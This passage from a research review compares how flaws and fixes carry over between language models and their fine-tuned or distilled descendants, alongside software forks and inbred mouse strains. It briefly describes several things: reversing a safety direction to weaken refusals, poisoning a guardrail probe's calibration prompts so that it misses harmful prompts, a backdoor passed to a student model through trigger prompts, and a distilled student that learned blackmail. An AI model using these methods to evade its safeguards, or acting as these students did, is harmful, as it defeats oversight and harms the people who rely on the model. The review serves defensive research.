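| Safety Direction Adapter | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 | +2.3 |
| RESTA | +5.9 | +2.2 | +1.6 | −0.5 | +2.3 |
| SafetyLock | +5.8 | +4.6 | −13.8 | −6.2 | −2.4 |

The adapter recovered 55 per cent of the average loss across the four scores and 173 per cent of the loss in refusing harmful requests. The second figure is above 100 because the patched models refused more than the source did. The source also became more cautious when the researchers patched it. The adapter therefore seems to push every model towards refusal rather than restore what a particular fine-tune has lost.

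The method also made some models worse, which the averages don't show. The overall scores of three Llama fine-tunes fell by one to two points. On four descendants of a much larger Qwen model, with 27 billion weights, refusals of harmful requests rose by 5.6 points, but acceptance of harmless ones fell by 7.6. Part of this drop comes from how the researchers calculated the direction. For two badly affected models, they replaced the harmless prompts used in the calculation with ordinary instructions, and acceptance of harmless requests then rose instead of falling.

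The size of these effects is uncertain. Three language models judged the answers, and all three agreed on only 22.4 per cent of them. Using a single judge could turn a measured gain in safety into a measured loss. The test prompts came from the same collections as the prompts used to build the adapter, and Han and Takahashi did not test it against attackers who adapt their requests to the patched model. They warn that someone could weaken refusals by reversing the sign of the direction.

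### Side effects of a fix

A fix that works may still change answers on unrelated subjects. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, propose that a developer declare, before training, which inputs an update is supposed to affect. They call the share of decisions that change outside this scope the update's leakage:

leakage = P(decision changes | input lies outside the declared scope)

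Measuring it requires only the old model, the new one and a supply of ordinary prompts. Nobody needs to know the right answers.

They trained updates on models with between 1.5 and 72 billion weights and tested them mainly on 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven subject areas. When they used LoRA to teach a model a subject or a policy, only about 7 to 36 per cent of the changed decisions fell within the declared scope, partly because the scopes were narrow. One policy applied to 8.9 per cent of the questions and changed 23.7 per cent of the decisions on them, or 2.1 per cent of all decisions. If an update like that also changed a tenth of the decisions outside its scope, only 19 per cent of its changes would be within scope.

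Average accuracy can hide these changes. After training on medicine, one Qwen model was 1.1 percentage points more accurate on questions outside medicine, but 9.9 per cent of its answers to those questions had changed. About 4.4 per cent had gone from wrong to right, 3.3 per cent from right to wrong, and 2.2 per cent from one wrong answer to another. A company that relied on the model for legal questions could find new errors in work it had already checked.

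Across 256 trained variants, leakage closely tracked the KL divergence between the old and new models' predictions on inputs outside the scope. Usama and Qadir therefore added a training term that keeps the new model's decisions close to the old one's on unlabelled prompts. This cut leakage three- to sevenfold for most of the LoRA updates. A few hundred to a few thousand prompts were then enough to certify, with a limited risk of error, that leakage was at most 5 per cent. Large intended changes remained, although one of two models lost part of a small gain in medicine.

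Anchoring is a form of distillation with the old model as the teacher, so it also preserves any faults the old model has outside the declared scope. It suits a developer who wants to correct one known flaw, but it would slow the removal of flaws nobody has noticed. The certificates apply only to clear-cut decisions. In open-ended chat, processing the same prompts in different batches changed the substance of 11 to 21 per cent of an unchanged model's answers, and no update received a certificate.

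### Guards built for the old weights

Installing a fix can also disrupt safeguards that depend on the model's activations. A guardrail probe is a small classifier that reads these activations and flags a prompt when its score reaches a threshold. An operator might set the threshold so that the probe flags 1 per cent of harmless prompts. If a corrected model replaces the old one, the same prompts produce different activations, and the old threshold may no longer give that rate.

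Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, kept probes and thresholds fixed while switching between published versions of models. In ten of 18 comparisons, which used 16 updates, the probe flagged at least twice as many harmless prompts after the update. In one, it flagged at most half as many, which made the guard more permissive than its operator intended. In the worst case, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01 to 15.12 per cent. Eight of the ten increases were in the first nine comparisons, but those also used a different input format, so the study does not show which kinds of update are riskiest.

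A common check would not have revealed the problem. It measures how reliably harmful prompts score higher than harmless ones, where 1 is perfect, and it changed by at most 0.0058 in the comparisons where the probe failed. For example, suppose harmless scores follow a bell curve and the threshold flags the top 1 per cent of them. If an update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, the ranking does not change, but about 15 per cent of harmless prompts are now flagged.

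Correcting this takes little work. Shire and Kim ran stored harmless prompts through the updated model and chose a new threshold, which returned the rate to its target in all nine of the first comparisons. The stored prompts need protection, though. If an attacker replaced ten in a thousand of them with harmful prompts that score very highly, those ten would fill the 1 per cent that the probe may flag, and the threshold would rise to match their scores. In the experiment, the probe then caught less than 2 per cent of harmful prompts.

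### Making the copy again

The owner of an old copy can make a new one from a corrected source instead of patching the old one. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that a new copy made this way can lack abilities that the correction only hid in the source.

Researchers trained one small language model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. To remove the Korean from the bilingual model, they trained it to match the English-only model's predictions on both languages until the two behaved almost identically. When they then fine-tuned both on Korean text, the formerly bilingual model learned the language much faster. A third model, trained from random weights to match the English-only model, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. An experiment that removed multiplication and division but kept addition and subtraction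 had the same result.

The network with two hidden units suggests why. Its correction sets the second output weight to 0, so x₂ no longer affects the answer. But the unit that detects x₂ is still there, and a little further training can raise its output weight again. Training a fresh student only on the corrected answers doesn't push it to develop such a unit.

Developers rarely have a teacher as ideal as the English-only one, so the researchers repeated the experiment with teachers treated by three ordinary unlearning methods. Fresh students of these teachers also relearned more slowly than the teachers themselves, but the results depended on how well the teacher had been corrected. The weakest result in arithmetic came from a teacher that had lost many of the skills it was supposed to keep.

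Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also developed a compromise called UNDO. It damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation from the undamaged version. The student starts from

(1 − α) × unlearned weights + αβ × random noise

where α sets how much of the old model to erase and β scales the noise. A higher α makes the unwanted ability harder to recover but the repair longer. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, for 60 to 80 per cent of the computing cost. It also required labels for only 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data. These figures come from the small experimental models. On Gemma-2-2B, where the aim was to remove knowledge useful for weapons, UNDO made relearning harder but lowered general-knowledge scores by 4.88 per cent, and some other methods offered a similar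 balance. The researchers think that they trained this model too briefly, on an amount of text equal to 0.015 per cent of its original pretraining data.

This suggests that the owner of a student such as Cedar would do better to start again from fresh weights than to keep training the existing student on the corrected teacher's answers. Continued training might only teach Cedar to hide its fault, as it did with the bilingual model. However, Lee and colleagues gave their students the teacher's full probabilities, and Cedar's owner has only written answers. A fresh student can also pick up any bad habit that still shows in those answers, as happened in the experiments on Gemini's and Gemma's students.

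### Cost, access and proof

| Route | What the owner needs | Cost | Evidence that the flaw has gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the source's weight change | The source's weights before and after the fix, and a descendant still close to them | Simple arithmetic, plus testing | Tests of behaviour, which cannot reveal a hidden ability |
| Load a safety adapter | A well-behaved source of the same design | Minutes, once for a whole family of models | Higher average refusal scores on fixed prompts |
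| Repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected source | The corrected weights and the original training data | One fine-tuning run | The source's own tests, repeated because fine-tuning can undo a safeguard |
| Distil into a fresh student | A corrected teacher's outputs on a large amount of text | Up to that of training a new model | Slow relearning, shown mainly in small models |

How much proof an owner needs depends on the flaw. If a model agrees with wrong medicine doses, the harm comes from what it tells ordinary users, so a thorough test of its answers may be enough. Birch's makers could reasonably try adding Alder's correction, since training on contracts has probably not changed their model much. They would then have to test the corrected model on both dose questions and contracts, and reset any probes that read its activations.

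If anyone can download a model, testing its behaviour is not enough to show that dangerous knowledge is gone, because an attacker can fine-tune the model to bring it back. Before release, the owner has to try the same fine-tuning with several training settings and check whether the model relearns the knowledge faster than a model that never had it. Of the four routes, only distillation into a fresh or heavily damaged student has come close to passing this test.

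## How far the comparison with software forks holds

A software fork is a copy of a program's source code that other people then develop separately. Its developers face much the same problem as the makers of a fine-tuned model, because they inherit every bug in the original and have to add later fixes themselves. Forks have better records than models do, so researchers have been able to count many of the fixes that forks never received.

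### How a fix gets into a fork

Most open-source projects use Git, which records each change to the code as a commit listing the lines removed and added. A new fork starts with the original's whole history, including its bugs. Its makers can later merge the original's new commits, which brings in the fixes along with any other changes. Each merge moves the fork's branch point forward.

Developers who have taken a fork in another direction may not want every change from the original project. They can cherry-pick a fix, which means having Git apply just that commit, or copy the corrected lines by hand, but either way they first have to know that the fix exists. *PaReco* (Ramkisoen, Businge and colleagues) gives an example from QMK, a project that makes software for keyboards. In April 2021 the original project changed one line to stop a warning that appeared when the software was built. Three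 months later a fork still had the old line. The two projects had stopped exchanging changes in 2018, and the original had gained 5,315 commits since then, so the fork's developers could easily have overlooked this one.

### How many fixes go missing

The tool PaReco looks for such cases automatically. It takes a bug fix from one project and searches the latest version of the other for the lines the fix removed and the lines it added. Ramkisoen and colleagues ran it on 182 pairs of an original and a fork, as they stood in the summer of 2021. They looked for missing fixes in both directions, so they count 364 pairs. They chose pairs in which both projects had stayed active for at least six months after they stopped exchanging changes.

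The tool found 1,008 missed fixes, and 957 of them were fixes to the original that the fork lacked. For all 7,381 fixes made in the originals, the results were:

| What the tool found in the fork | Number of fixes |
|---|---|
| The buggy lines | 957 |
| The corrected lines | 1,062 |
| Some of each | 92 |
| Neither | 1,198 |
| No file of that name in that place | 1,773 |
| Code in a language the tool could not read | 2,292 |
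| Error | 7 |

The first three rows cover the 2,111 fixes that clearly mattered to the fork, and 45 per cent of these were missing. About half were present because the fork's makers had either copied them or solved the same problem themselves. The tool could not classify over half of all the fixes, and it treated renamed files as missing, so the true number of missed fixes may be higher.

Missing a fix is not always dangerous. The QMK change only removed a warning. *MOVis* (Delgado Cervantes, Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) gives another example from Apache Kafka, a system for passing data between programs. Kafka's developers had deleted an obsolete function, but LinkedIn's fork still had it. PaReco counts this as a missed fix too, although the leftover function mainly makes the code harder to maintain.

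The median missed or half-applied fix in the original study had been available for 27 weeks. *Refactoring-Aware Patch Integration Across Structurally Divergent Java Forks* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2025) reports a median lag of 52 weeks for many missed patches, but that figure is the median of the average delays in 97 projects. Both figures underestimate the full delay, because every one of these fixes was still at least partly missing when the researchers checked.

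Forks that keep exchanging changes with the original can receive its changes much faster. *Mind the Gap* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) started with 2,000 popular GitHub projects, which had 5.8 million forks in total. Most forks are temporary or inactive, so the researchers kept only the 3,820 that had recent activity, some popularity with users and at least 100 commits of their own. They counted a delay as a lag if it was longer than the average for that stage of a change's transfer, such as the wait for a fork to adopt it. Among the lagging changes, the median time from original to fork was 6.8 days.

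They also followed 33,767 commits from when they were written, through their acceptance into the original, to their arrival in the last fork that took them. Waiting for the forks accounted for 72.9 per cent of the total time, and 38.8 per cent of the commits lagged at this stage. Even among forks that had taken in changes more than 1,000 times, 414 still took over ten days on average to do so.

The gap between 6.8 days and 27 weeks arises largely because the studies counted different things. Zhu and colleagues measured only changes that eventually reached a fork, while Ramkisoen and colleagues measured only fixes that had not fully arrived, so neither figure is the typical delay for all fixes.

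Fixes also start in forks, and most of that work never reaches the original. Developers usually offer a change through a pull request, a proposal that the original's maintainers can accept or reject. According to Zhu and colleagues, maintainers accepted about 90 per cent of these proposals, but developers of the median fork had submitted only 7.19 per cent of its own commits this way. Much of the rest was probably customization that the original's maintainers would not want.

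The researchers searched the forks' own commits for changes that other projects could use, and reviewed 153 cases in which a security-related change was missing from the original or from another fork. In 83 of them, the project without the change was potentially still exposed. These cases concern fixes made in forks, so they do not measure how long forks wait for fixes from the original. They are also not a random sample, and some involved weak build settings rather than a known way to attack the program.

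Even when the researchers found a missing fix, projects rarely adopted it. The researchers sent 73 proposals to the projects concerned, and maintainers had accepted three by the time the paper appeared. GitHub's anti-abuse systems also restricted the researchers' accounts because the accounts were sending automated proposals to so many projects.

### Why a patch may no longer fit

Even when a fork's maintainers know about a fix, they may not be able to apply it. Ogenrwot and Businge took 478 missed fixes from Java projects and tried to use Git to cherry-pick each one into the project that lacked it. The attempt failed for 309 of them, or 64.6 per cent. LinkedIn's fork of Kafka accounts for 232 of the failures, but the failure rate was higher in the other projects, where 77 of 85 attempts failed.

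Git places a change by matching the text around it. One Kafka fix, which corrected how a function wrote data, went into LinkedIn's fork without trouble because the function was the same in both. Another produced 12 conflicts in five files, partly because the two versions had different names for the same quantity. Programmers often refactor, which means renaming or moving parts of a program without changing what it does. In 283 of the 309 failures, the fix touched code that the receiving project had refactored. Ogenrwot and Businge attribute these failures to refactoring, though the overlap does not prove that refactoring caused every one.

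They built a tool called RePatch that temporarily undoes the refactoring, applies the fix and then restores the new names and locations. They report that it integrated 163 of the 309 failed fixes, but their summary gives 155 of 292. The summary's figure is also their count of cases where the tool only reduced the number of conflicting files, so it is unclear how many fixes went in completely. They counted a fix as integrated if it caused no conflicts in the text, which does not show that the bug was gone.

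### The fork that nobody maintained

Edera's *TARmageddon (CVE-2025-62518)* describes a bug that the security company found in August 2025 in a family of forks. The oldest was async-tar, a library for unpacking tar archives in the programming language Rust. Its successive forks were tokio-tar, krata-tokio-tar and astral-tokio-tar, and all four libraries had the bug.

A tar archive stores files one after another. Each file follows a header that gives its size, so a program knows how far to skip to reach the next file. Some files have two headers, an older type and a newer one. If the older header gave a size of zero and the newer one gave the true size, the libraries used the older one, skipped nothing, and read the file's contents as further entries in the archive. An attacker could hide a second archive inside such a file, and the library would unpack files that a security scanner had not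 checked. One of those files could replace a configuration file and make the computer run the attacker's code.

Normally, a library's developers fix a flaw once and everyone who uses the library can install the update, but here each fork needed its own fix. Edera had patches ready within a day, but neither async-tar nor tokio-tar listed a contact for security problems, so the company had to track down their maintainers. Its patch did not suit async-tar, which had a different structure, so that library's maintainer wrote another.

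The most popular of the four was tokio-tar, with more than five million downloads. It was last updated in July 2023, according to The Hacker News (2025). According to Edera's timeline, the tokio-tar project replied and Edera shared the patch. No corrected version followed. RustSec, a public database of Rust security flaws, lists no patched version in its entry *tokio-tar parses PAX extended headers incorrectly, allows file smuggling* (2025) and recommends switching to another library. Edera recommended astral-tokio-tar, whose maintainers had fixed the bug.

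A program could contain the faulty code without being at risk. One project that used the library never called the function that unpacked files. Edera's own products included krata-tokio-tar, but the company says those products were safe because they did not use the faulty operations anywhere critical.

The repair also left a related bug in tar, the original Rust library. Edera had suggested tar as a temporary substitute because it handled this kind of archive correctly. According to Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-33055*, tar had almost the opposite fault, ignoring the newer header whenever the older one gave a nonzero size. Nobody noticed this while astral-tokio-tar was being fixed. RustSec's *Advisories with keyword 'tar'* lists another flaw under the same title for tar in March 2026 and for astral-tokio-tar five weeks later. The shared title suggests a common inherited bug but does not prove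 it.

### Where code and weights differ

Like a software fork, a fine-tuned model has the faults its source had at the branch point and gets a later fix only if someone applies it. The tokio-tar case, in which the most popular version stayed broken while a corrected related version was available, would be much the same with models. The comparison is almost exact for the text files that come with a model, such as the tokenizer settings that several makers of Phi-4 versions corrected by hand.

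Finding out whether a fault remains is much harder with model weights than with code. A programmer can search a fork for the lines that a fix removed, but a model has no such lines. Retraining may change millions of weights slightly to remove one fault, and fine-tuning may already have changed the same weights in the descendant. Comparing the weights will not usually show whether the fault remains, so the owner has to test the model's answers, and a good result covers only the questions in the test. Faults in code can be hard to find too, as the one in tar shows, but once someone found that fault, they could point to the condition that caused it.

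Git also stops when a cherry-picked patch does not match the fork's code and marks the conflict, so the fork's maker knows that the fix is missing. Adding a weight change to a model is just arithmetic, so it causes no error as long as the two models have the same shape, even if the result is useless. When Lin and colleagues took the weight change from fine-tuning an early checkpoint and added it to a much later one, only testing revealed the damage.

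RePatch closely resembles the methods that reorder a network's units before adding a weight change. A refactored program and a reordered network both behave as before, although their parts have moved. But a tool can often match a renamed function to its old name exactly, whereas the units of two separately trained networks match only approximately.

A code patch can have side effects, and the first correction to Phi-4's settings caused a new fault. A programmer can usually narrow the search for these effects by checking which parts of the program use the changed lines. But in most language models, nearly every input passes through the changed weights, which helps explain why updates on one subject altered answers on others in Usama and Qadir's experiments.

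Fixes also last longer in code than in models. Once a fork has a fix, work on an unrelated part of the program does not normally undo it, but Guo and colleagues found that training a model on harmless examples can remove its refusals. The studies of forks count fixes that never arrived, so their figures probably understate the problem for fine-tuned models, which can also lose fixes they already had.

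### Whether distillation is closer to a rewrite

A student model contains none of its teacher's weights unless the two started from the same model. In that respect, distillation is more like writing a new program that gives the same answers than like forking the existing one. This is an argument by analogy, but experiments on student models can test the predictions that follow from it.

Suppose a program calculates doses of a medicine at 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, up to a maximum of 500 milligrams. It has three bugs. It rounds every weight up to the next multiple of ten kilograms, so a patient who weighs 61 kilograms gets 350 milligrams instead of 305. It doesn't apply the maximum to patients above 150 kilograms. And it runs any code typed into the patient-name field. A programmer who has never seen the code writes a replacement from a record of past doses for patients between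 40 and 120 kilograms.

The new program will probably round weights up, because the rounding appears in the record and looks like a deliberate rule. The programmer will probably apply the 500-milligram maximum to everyone, since every patient above 90 kilograms in the record received that dose. The bug in the name field will disappear, because it never affected a dose. If student models behaved like this, they would inherit only the faults that appear in their training answers.

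A student model inherits some of its teacher's flaws but not others. It does not inherit malicious code from the teacher's files. CTGT's student, trained on financial answers, did not adopt its teacher's censorship of political subjects. In the attack that Song and Zheng describe, however, a student acquired a backdoor from training prompts that contained the trigger.

Other student models inherited more than the comparison with a rewritten program would suggest. Hinton and colleagues trained a small network that learned to recognize 3s without seeing one, and a student of Gemini learned to blackmail people even after the researchers had deleted the role-play prompts. In the dosing example, this would be like a new program that also failed to apply the maximum dose above 150 kilograms, although its author had no records of such patients.

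This is probably because a programmer fills gaps in the record using knowledge of what the program is for, while a student model extends patterns in the teacher model's other answers. Imitation alone gives the student no way to distinguish a rule from a mistake. A fault that reflects a general tendency of the teacher should therefore survive distillation more often than one confined to a few unusual inputs, unless the training data include those inputs.

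The analogy is weakest when teacher and student start from the same weights. The student is then more like a programmer who has the code from just before a change and edits it until its outputs match the new version's. One way to do this is to make the same change, including any effects that do not appear in the outputs. That would explain why subliminal learning is strongest between models with the same base.

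A student model usually cannot take its teacher's later fixes directly, just as a rewritten program cannot take the original's patches. The patch changes lines that the new program does not have, so its author needs a description of the bug to repair it separately. The maintainer of async-tar had to do something similar, even though that library shared an ancestor with the others. A student's owner can make this kind of repair with corrected examples, as Conmy did with honest answers to questions about China. A teacher's developer may therefore help the owners of students more by publishing the questions that exposed a fault than by publishing only corrected weights.

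## How far the comparison with biological inheritance holds

Researchers who study families of models borrow words such as parent, sibling and mutation from biology. The comparison is fairly close for flaws, since an animal gets its parents' faulty genes at conception much as a copy gets its source's faults at the branch point. It is weaker for fixes, because models lack the barrier that animals have against passing fixes to their offspring.

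### Germ cells and body cells

In mammals, only germ cells, which become eggs and sperm, pass genes to the next generation. All other cells are body cells, and their DNA dies with the animal. The two kinds separate early in the embryo, so a later change to a body cell normally can't reach an egg or sperm. The German biologist August Weismann argued for this separation in the late nineteenth century, when many people still believed that parents could pass on traits they had acquired in life, such as a blacksmith's strong arms.

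A gene therapy can therefore help a patient without protecting the patient's children. *AAV-CRB2 protects against vision loss* describes a treatment for mice with a defect in Crb1, a gene whose defects can cause inherited sight loss in people. The researchers used a virus to carry a related human gene, CRB2, into the retina, and the treatment protected the mice against vision loss. But the new gene is in the eye cells. A treated mouse's eggs or sperm still contain the defective Crb1, which its pups inherit.

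Alder, the invented model that agreed with wrong doses of medicine, fits this pattern only in part. Its exact copy from March missed the retraining in May, just as a child born before a parent's gene therapy misses the therapy. But a child conceived after the therapy still lacks it, while a copy of Alder downloaded in June has the correction. The weights used to answer users are the same weights that people copy, so a copy inherits whatever the source has acquired by the time it is copied, including any bad habit from its last week of training.

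Alder's filter is closer to the gene therapy, because people who download the model don't get it. But a student model trained on the filtered answers can still learn from them, as a child can learn good habits from a parent without inheriting genes for them.

Biologists can also edit a fertilized egg, which can change the germ cells as well as the rest of the body. One group did this to repair a flaw that had spread through a widely used strain of laboratory mice.

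### The rd8 mutation

Laboratories breed inbred strains of mice, whose members are almost genetically identical, so that researchers can attribute a difference between two animals to the experiment. The strain C57BL/6 split in 1951, when the Jackson Laboratory in Maine sent some of its mice to the US National Institutes of Health. Those mice gave rise to C57BL/6N, and the ones that stayed to C57BL/6J.

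According to Mouse Genome Informatics, a public database, every subline of C57BL/6N mice has a mutation called rd8, and no subline of C57BL/6J does. The mutation deletes a single letter from the gene Crb1, which cuts off the end of the protein. Another subline, descended from mice that the National Institutes of Health gave to Donald Bailey in 1961, also has the mutation, so it must have arisen between 1951 and 1961. A model's developer could date a flaw in the same way by testing descendants that branched off at different times, though fine-tuning may have removed the flaw from some of them.

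More than half a century after the split, Mattapallil, Wawrousek and colleagues (2012), in *The Rd8 Mutation of the Crb1 Gene Is Present in Vendor Lines*, reported that several genetically modified mouse strains had eye lesions that did not follow the expected pattern of inheritance. The lesions appeared at various stages of backcrossing, in which a breeder repeatedly crosses mice with a standard strain until nearly all their other genes come from it. They looked like the damage that rd8 causes. The researchers found the mutation in embryonic stem cells and in the C57BL/6N mice that commercial breeders sold, so backcrossing, which was meant to standardize the mice, had given them the flaw.

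Mice without Ccl2 and Cx3cr1, two genes involved in immune signalling, also lost retinal cells early, and scientists had attributed this to the missing genes. *Ccl2, Cx3cr1 and Ccl2/Cx3cr1 chemokine deficiencies are not sufficient to cause age-related retinal degeneration* explains that the rd8 mutation was responsible. The researchers backcrossed the mice to make lines free of rd8, then used these to re-examine what the missing genes do.

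Breeding can separate a flaw from a wanted change because the two are usually in different places in the genome. Suppose a laboratory has deleted a gene G in C57BL/6N mice and crosses them with C57BL/6J mice. Every pup then has one faulty and one sound copy of Crb1, and one deleted and one intact copy of G. When these pups breed with each other, a quarter of their offspring have two sound copies of Crb1. If G is on another chromosome, a quarter of those also lack G, so one in sixteen of all the offspring can found a line that keeps the deletion without the flaw. The makers of a fine-tuned model have no such procedure, because its flaw and its new skill may depend on the same weights.

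The healthy parent can introduce its own flaw. C57BL/6J mice have a mutation that disables Nnt, a gene involved in energy metabolism that is intact in C57BL/6N mice. *Whole‐body glucose tolerance is impaired in male and female congenic mice* notes that studies disagree about how much the mutation affects blood sugar control, although restoring the gene improved it in one study. A laboratory that uses C57BL/6J to remove rd8 should therefore also check for the Nnt mutation. The researchers who tested the CRB2 therapy confirmed that their mice had neither mutation.

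In *Correction of the Crb1rd8 Allele and Retinal Phenotype in C57BL/6N Mice*, Low, Krebs and colleagues (2014) repaired the gene directly. They injected fertilized eggs with instructions for an enzyme that cuts the faulty gene, along with short pieces of DNA containing the correct sequence. Under the best conditions, 8 of 30 live-born mice had the correction. Many were mosaics, with the repair in only some cells, so a breeder had to test their offspring to learn whether it had reached the germ cells. Mice with one repaired and one faulty copy had normal retinas. The researchers also added a few extra changes to the repaired gene so that a simple test could distinguish it from a gene that was never faulty, whereas a correction spread across millions of a model's weights has no comparable marker.

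The repair produced a new line of mice but did not fix the existing ones. Three years later, Concas, Cater and colleagues were still working with a C57BL/6N strain that had rd8 (*A scoring system for the evaluation of the mutated Crb1/rd8-derived retinal lesions*, 2017), because a large international programme used it as the standard of comparison for modified mice. The white spots that rd8 causes in the retina could hide similar damage caused by the genes under study. Like the owners of software forks that never received a fix, the programme's researchers had to work around the flaw.

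### Muller's ratchet

Breeding the mice with another strain could at least replace their faulty gene with a sound one. An organism that reproduces asexually passes on its genome as a single block, so its offspring get all of its harmful mutations and sometimes a new one. The geneticist Hermann Muller described the consequence in 1964. The individuals with the fewest mutations are the fittest, but they can still die out by chance. If mutations never reverse, nothing can recreate that group, and the group with the next-fewest mutations takes its place. Biologists call each loss a click of Muller's ratchet.

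John Haigh gave the standard mathematical model in 1978. As Etheridge, Pfaffelhuber and Wakolbinger (2007) explain in *How often does the ratchet click?*, each member of a new generation picks a parent at random, with a lower chance of picking one that has more mutations. A parent with k mutations has a relative fitness of (1 − s)ᵏ. In the long run, the expected size of the least-loaded class is about

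n₀ = N · exp(−U/s)

Here N is the population size, U is the average number of new harmful mutations per offspring, and s is the fraction by which each mutation lowers fitness.

The formula comes from a balance between mutation and selection. Let α be the average number of mutations per individual in a very large population. In Haigh's model, selection lowers this average to α(1 − s) and new mutations add U, so it stays the same from one generation to the next when

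α = α(1 − s) + U

which gives α = U/s. The number of mutations follows a Poisson distribution, in which the share of individuals with none is exp(−α). Multiplying this share by N gives n₀.

With N = 10,000, U = 0.1 and s = 0.02, the average individual has five mutations. Since exp(−5) is about 0.0067, the least-loaded class has about 67 members. With more harmful mutations (s = 0.05), it would have about 1,353. With milder ones (s = 0.01), its expected size would be 0.45, less than one individual, so the class could not last. Mild mutations accumulate most easily because selection does little to remove the individuals that have them.

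The size of the class does not fix the speed of the ratchet. Metzger and Eule (2013), in *Muller's ratchet with overlapping generations*, explain that the rate depends on n₀ multiplied by s, and that clicks become exponentially rare when this product is much greater than 1. In the example it is about 1.35. Etheridge and colleagues use a different quantity,

γ = U / (s · ln(NU))

and find that clicks are extremely rare when it is below 0.5. Here it is 5/6.9, or 0.72, which puts the example in the range where the time between clicks is roughly proportional to n₀. By either measure, this population would keep losing its best class.

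Metzger and Eule cite several experiments in which biologists observed the ratchet. Biologists have also used it to explain the decay of the Y chromosome, most of which does not recombine. *A small noise approximation for Muller's Ratchet* (2026) calls the ratchet a textbook model for the advantage of reproducing with recombination.

### Recombination and merging

Recombination gives an offspring a mixture of its parents' genes. Suppose one parent has a harmful mutation in gene A, the other has one in gene B, and the offspring gets each gene from either parent with equal chance. (This example ignores the fact that real animals have two copies of most genes.) A quarter of the offspring will have neither mutation, half will have one, and a quarter will have both. The average is still one mutation, but the offspring with neither are better off than both parents, and selection can favour them.

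A little recombination can be enough to stop harmful mutations from building up. *A little bit of sex prevents mutation accumulation* models a plant that reproduces mainly by cloning itself. Without recombination, the ratchet would click every 32 to 3,570 generations in a population of 1,000, depending on the formula and how harmful each mutation is. A recombination rate of 6 per cent restored the class of plants with the fewest harmful mutations within one generation cycle.

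Bacteria can take up stray DNA from dead cells, and according to the model in *Horizontal Gene Transfer Can Rescue Prokaryotes from Muller's Ratchet*, this can also stop the ratchet. The result is surprising because the stray DNA has about U/s + 1 harmful mutations per genome, compared with U/s in living cells, so on average a transfer adds more of them than it removes. Frequent transfers still help, presumably because a few cells replace a faulty gene with a sound one and then outbreed the rest.

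Laufer and colleagues liken merging models to sexual reproduction, though they left merges out of their analysis of family resemblance and found them much rarer than other kinds of descendant. But an equal merge averages the parents' weights. If one fine-tune has the unwanted weight change (1, 0) and another has (0, 1), the merge always has (0.5, 0.5), half of each fault, whereas recombination would produce the faultless (0, 0) a quarter of the time. Developers can come closer to recombination by making many merges, in different proportions or with layers from different parents, and keeping the one that tests best. As with the bacteria, the benefit would come from choosing among the results.

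Neither breeding nor model merging can remove a flaw that both parents have. Breeding C57BL/6N mice with each other will never remove the rd8 mutation. Likewise, merging two fine-tuned models will usually keep a flaw from their common source, unless the fine-tuning had already weakened it.

### Going back to an older version

Lines of models meet some of the conditions for a ratchet. Most descendants have a single parent, and Laufer and colleagues found models nearly 40 generations from the original. Suppose each round of fine-tuning has a 5 per cent chance of destroying a safeguard, and nobody restores it. After five generations, 77 per cent of lines would still have the safeguard, but after 40 only 13 per cent would. Users' choices might not slow the loss, because a fault that nobody notices does not make a model less popular, so its selection coefficient (Haigh's s) is close to zero.

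Losing the best class is permanent only if no copy of it remains. Anyone with access to the original file can start a new line from it. Mouse breeders can do something similar with frozen embryos, but a wild population has no such reserve. Starting again from the original also means losing later improvements and fixes, which someone then has to add again. Users of a hosted model may not have this option, because the provider can withdraw the old version.

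### Why sibling models can be more alike than parent and child

Animal mutations are random in the sense that they do not arise because the animal needs them. Changes to a model usually have a purpose, and many people fine-tune models for similar purposes with the same software. Laufer and colleagues found signs of this in their data on 1.86 million Hugging Face models. They treated each model's metadata, including its licence, languages and task, as its DNA. They then scored how much two models' metadata terms overlapped, giving more weight to rare terms.

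Models in the same family were more alike than random pairs, as a biologist would expect. However, two fine-tunes of the same parent were on average more alike than either was to the parent. Random mutation should have the opposite effect. Suppose that each child changes a label with probability m, independently of its siblings. It matches its parent with probability 1 − m. If changed labels never agree by coincidence, two siblings match only when neither has changed, with probability (1 − m)², which is lower. But if every change is to the same new label, siblings also match when both have changed, and the probability becomes

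(1 − m)² + m²

Siblings match each other more often than they match their parent only if m, the chance that a label changes between parent and child, is above one half. With m = 0.8, a child matches its parent 20 per cent of the time and its sibling 68 per cent of the time. So for siblings to be closer to each other than to their parent, at least some labels must change often and in the same direction.

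The changes tended to go one way. Fine-tunes and their parents had different licences in about 15 per cent of 320,065 cases, and 84 per cent of those changes fitted a single ordering, broadly from restrictive licences to permissive ones. For example, Google's Gemma licence restricts some uses, but fine-tunes that dropped it most often had Apache 2.0 or MIT licences, which have no such limits. Descendants also tended to list fewer languages, with a strong drift towards English alone.

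The study compared metadata and model cards, which people and software write about a model, and did not examine weights or answers. It therefore cannot show how often descendants inherit a flaw. A licence label has no effect on what a model says, so two siblings with identical labels may differ in whether they refuse a dangerous request. The study also suggests that it would be a mistake to assume a flaw shared by siblings came from their common source. If many makers fine-tune the same source on the same popular dataset, their models may share a flaw that the source never had.

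A warning about a flaw in a parent model could easily be missing from its child's model card. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent's card was on average about twice as long as its child's, and that about 30 per cent of the derived models had cards labelled as automatically generated. They did not check which passages had disappeared.

### Models as an evolving population

Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, goes further and treats lines of models as a population under selection. The theory assumes that new models resemble the ones they come from, that models vary, and that some leave more descendants than others. Dalla Riva uses it to study which differences between situations such models will learn to recognize.

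Suppose two situations are equally common, and in a certain kind of sentence the next word is always "safe" in one and always "toxic" in the other. A model that cannot distinguish the situations does best by giving each word a probability of one half. Its extra loss on each such sentence is ln 2, or about 0.69. If these sentences make up 1 per cent of the training text, the average extra loss is 0.0069, and a preference for simpler models may remove the distinction. If they never occur in training, ignoring the distinction adds no loss, and the fault appears only when people use the model.

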